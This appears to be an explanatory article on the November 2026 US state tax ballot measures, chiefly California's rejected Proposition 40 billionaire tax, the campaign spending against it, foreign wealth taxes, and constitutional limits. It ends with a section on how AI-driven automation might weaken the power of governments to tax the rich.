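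### The votes of November 2026

| Measure | What it would do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 40 | tax billionaires' wealth once, at 5% | rejected, 52% to 53% against |
| California, Proposition 41 | audit programmes funded by certain new taxes | rejected |
| California, Proposition 42 | ban new state taxes on personal property, including financial assets | approved, about 51% in favour |
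| California, Proposition 3 | make existing higher rates on top incomes permanent | approved |
| Washington, I-645 | repeal a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million and ban income taxes | rejected, so the tax stays |
| Colorado, Amendment 87 | replace a flat income tax with six rates | approved, 51.4% in a preliminary count |

Proposition 40, California's proposed billionaire tax, was losing by 52.8% to 47.2% in the Associated Press count on 9 November (Hwang, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). By 20 November, the AP put the vote against it at 52% (ABC News, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, 2026). Proposition 42, a ban on wealth taxes, led by only 2.6 points with about 96% of votes counted (Political Wire, *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes*, 2026). These figures could still change slightly because California has until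 11 December to certify its results.

Washington's tax starts in 2028 and covers about 30,000 taxpayers. The state's high court had ruled that opponents could not force a referendum on it because it raises revenue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Washington State Millionaires’ Tax Spared From Voter Referendum* (2026). The repeal initiative still put the tax to a vote. Voters had not voted for an income tax since 1932, according to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep ‘millionaires tax’ after election night returns* (2026).

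Colorado is replacing its flat 4.4% income tax with rates from 3.7% to 8.4%, and people with taxable income below $510,834 should pay less than before, according to Marsden (2026), in *5 states vote for major changes to income tax*. Someone with $2 million of taxable income will pay about $144,000 instead of $88,000. The state expects nearly $2 billion of extra revenue in the first full year. By contrast, voters in North Carolina and Iowa approved measures that make future income tax increases harder.

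### What the campaign cost

Published totals for the campaign against the billionaire tax range from $170 million to nearly $400 million, mainly because some include contributions to two countermeasures. The Fair Political Practices Commission, California's campaign finance regulator, lists the largest contributors to each committee. Its lists (FPPC 2026) show $169.8 million against the tax, Proposition 40, and $59.0 million and $159.4 million for the countermeasures, Propositions 41 and 42, or about $388 million in all.

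Nearly all of this money went through one committee, Building a Better California, whose top donors were Sergey Brin and the investor John Doerr. It gave the three campaigns $376.7 million, close to the $378 million that Hwang reports. The Associated Press's figure of more than $333 million raised by one committee is probably based on an earlier count. Kiernan (2026) rounds the total up to nearly $400 million in the Wall Street Journal article *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*.

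The tax's supporters raised far less, $33.4 million. A union of health care workers gave almost all of the $32.4 million raised by one committee, and other unions gave about $1 million. The FPPC lists the $32.4 million under each of the three measures because the committee campaigned on all of them, so adding the three figures would count the same money three times. Opponents outspent supporters by nearly 12 to 1 overall and by about 5 to 1 on Proposition 40 alone.

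The imbalance follows from the stakes. An owner who would owe a tax T gains from spending m on a campaign whenever:

m < Δp × T

Here Δp is the amount by which the spending lowers the probability of the tax. Brin spent more than $100 million on the campaign and would have owed about $12 billion under the tax, according to Croucher (2026), in *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox*. The spending was worthwhile to him if it lowered the probability of the tax by one percentage point. Patients who would each have gained a few hundred dollars of health care had no comparable reason to donate.

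The countermeasures worked against the tax in two ways that ordinary advertising does not. Kiernan reports that they forced the union to spend most of its available funds on gathering signatures earlier in the year. They also increased the share of the vote the tax needed. The California Secretary of State's official guide warned that if either countermeasure received more "yes" votes than Proposition 40, courts might block the tax even if a majority had approved it. Proposition 40 therefore needed more than about 51% to be safe.

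### Why income taxes passed where the asset tax failed

Californians do not always support taxes on high incomes. Only 39% voted in 2006 for a new 1.7% tax on incomes above $400,000 to fund preschools, and only 42% voted in 2022 for a new 1.75% tax on incomes above $2 million, mostly to fund electric vehicles. Proposition 40 did better than both. Massachusetts approved a tax on the rich in 2022 (Auxier 2022, *Lessons From the 2022 State Ballot Measures*).

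Voters have been more willing to keep existing taxes than to approve new ones. Californians extended their higher top rates in 2016 with 63% of the vote and made them permanent in 2026. Washington voters refused to repeal a tax on large capital gains in 2024, by 64% to 36%, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington I 2109, Repeal Capital Gains Tax Initiative (2024)*. They later kept the new income tax, which the legislature had already passed. But seven of the eight earlier income tax measures in Washington had failed, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington voters decided on eight ballot measures related to personal income taxes*.

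Who would receive the money mattered too. The California Teachers Association gave $60.5 million to the campaign for Proposition 3, which supports schools, and opposed Proposition 40, which would mainly have funded health care. No committee against Proposition 3 raised enough money to appear on the regulator's lists. Colorado's measure had a different advantage, a tax cut for most people, and it won even though the governor and the governor-elect, both Democrats, opposed it (Alvarez 2026, *Colorado voters embrace tax-the-rich Amendment 87*).

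The asset tax was also easier to attack. Opponents claimed that it was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts, and supporters of Proposition 42 promoted their measure as protection for pensions. Voters know roughly what an income tax bracket is and whether they are in it, but they have less experience of a wealth tax. They also had reason to worry that rich people would leave, because California relies heavily on their income tax.

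One election can't distinguish between these explanations. Proposition 40 combined a tax on assets with a one-off charge, a residence date that had already passed, and an earmark for health care, and voters could only accept or reject the whole package. It would have passed if three more voters in every hundred had switched sides. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, sees the defeat as part of a long anti-tax tradition, while Jacobin's *A History of Taxing the Rich in California* (2026) calls it one lost battle. The mixed record since 2006 fits neither account well. But the electorate was unusually favourable to Democrats, so the next attempt may face a harder one.

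CalMatters' *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026) points out that Proposition 42 stops legislators who disliked how Proposition 40 was drafted from writing a better asset tax. Only another ballot measure can undo the ban. Proposition 42 also forbids certain retroactive taxes. This could rule out taxing people based on where they lived before the tax was announced, which is the easiest way to keep them from avoiding it by leaving. The union says it will try again in 2028.

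### Decisions in other countries

French legislators have split over Zucman's 2% minimum tax. In February 2025 the National Assembly passed a version for fortunes above €100 million by 116 votes to 39. The Senate rejected it in June, and in October the Assembly voted down a similar budget amendment by 228 to 172. Many more deputies voted the second time, so the first result was a poor guide to the tax's support. Any French version would also have to satisfy the Constitutional Council, which ruled in 2012 that a heavy wealth tax needs a ceiling linked to the taxpayer's income. Such a ceiling would protect the billionaires a minimum tax is meant to reach, because they report little income.

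In November 2025, 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% federal tax on inheritances and gifts above 50 million francs. In 2015, 71% had rejected a 20% inheritance tax, so the high rate was not the only problem. Yet the cantons have kept their yearly wealth taxes for generations. These taxes have low rates and cover many people besides the very rich. Private investors' capital gains are generally exempt from tax, and Swiss asset owners may tolerate the wealth tax partly because it takes the place of a capital gains tax.

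Norway kept its wealth tax after wealthy residents left in 2022, and it made leaving more expensive. Under rules introduced in 2024, emigrants have to pay the tax on their unrealised gains within 12 years instead of postponing it indefinitely. The Labour Party, which defended the wealth tax, stayed in power after the September 2025 election, but the party that came second wanted to abolish the tax.

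Parliaments passed most European repeals of wealth taxes, including those in Denmark and Sweden, without a popular vote. Finland ended its tax in 2006, and France narrowed its tax to real estate in 2018. Repeal is not always final. Spain cancelled its wealth tax in 2008, brought it back in 2011 during its debt crisis, and added a national tax on fortunes above €3 million in 2022. Taxpayers can subtract the regional wealth tax they pay from the national one, so Madrid's richest residents no longer gain much from the region's zero rate.

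### What the American Constitution allows

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment of 1913 exempts taxes on income from this rule. If a wealth tax is direct and is not a tax on income, the rule makes it unworkable. Suppose two states have a million residents each, and Congress wants $2 billion from their billionaires. Each state must supply $1 billion. If the billionaires in one state own $100 billion and those in the other own $10 billion, the first group pays 1% of its wealth and the second pays 10%.

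Supporters of a wealth tax argue that the framers meant "direct taxes" to cover little more than taxes on land and a fixed tax per person. In 1796 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on carriages, which are also property, even though the tax was not divided among the states by population. Opponents cite an 1895 ruling that a tax on the income from property was direct.

In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court did not decide whether Congress can tax unrealised gains as income. It upheld a one-time tax on American shareholders' portions of undistributed foreign profits because the company had already realised the income. Four of the nine justices wrote that Congress can't tax unrealised gains as income without dividing the tax among the states. If a fifth justice agreed, the Court would block the minimum tax on unrealised gains, and probably a federal wealth tax as well. If it did so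 after the government had collected the tax for several years, the Treasury might owe refunds about as large as those for the tariffs.

The rule also limits a land value tax. A tax on land is the clearest case of a direct tax, so Congress could not tax land at a uniform 5%, but states could. Federal taxes on inheritances, sales and company profits are legally safer. Senator Sanders's levy on AI company shares would raise the same legal question as a wealth tax.

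State constitutions add limits of their own. Washington's supreme court ruled in 1933 that income is property, which the state must tax at a uniform and low rate. The new 9.9% tax still faces a court challenge with major consequences for the state budget, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Voters Upheld Washington ‘Millionaires Tax.’ Will Courts Do the Same?*

### Whether AI weakens the power to tax

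Even a lawful tax needs a government willing to collect it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments serve citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines took over this work, strikes would lose their force and governments could get their revenue from a few AI companies. Those companies' owners could also spend more on politics.

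In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries. They found that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly after conscripting millions of people for the world wars, when voters accepted that the wealthy owed something in return. Wider voting rights and rising inequality had much less effect by themselves. If a country fought with drones instead of conscripts, its voters might never demand higher taxes on the rich for this reason.

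Oil states are the usual comparison. In a 2001 study of 113 countries, Michael Ross found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic, partly because governments with oil money could tax lightly and spend on patronage and police. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil revenue that had gone to foreign companies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, with high taxes on its citizens.

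These findings bear on who should own AI. Oil rulers controlled the money themselves, whereas private companies now hold the profits from AI. A large state fund that paid for most public spending would make a government more like an oil state, especially if it controlled the payments to citizens. Giving shares to individuals would avoid some of that risk. A government that relied on taxes from a few companies would be vulnerable to their leaving. California already has a mild form of this problem. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the billionaire tax as a bad financial deal, and opponents warned that it would drive away the people who pay much of the state's income tax.

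The opposite argument is that people will still be able to vote, however little their work is worth. Proposition 40 won at least 47% of the vote even though its opponents had twelve times as much money, and Colorado passed its tax over the governor's objections. But Californians also voted narrowly to restrict their own power to tax wealth, so the right to vote protects a tax only as long as its supporters can persuade enough voters.

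Compensating workers also takes a smaller share of owners' income in a larger economy. In a hypothetical economy with initial output of 100, wages fall from 65 to 30. If output rises to 120, owners receive 90, and restoring the lost wages takes 39% of their income. If output rises to 300, owners receive 270, and the same payment takes 13%. Owners might accept the lower rate more readily. However, they would still save 35 by defeating the tax, and they would have three times as much income to spend on fighting it.
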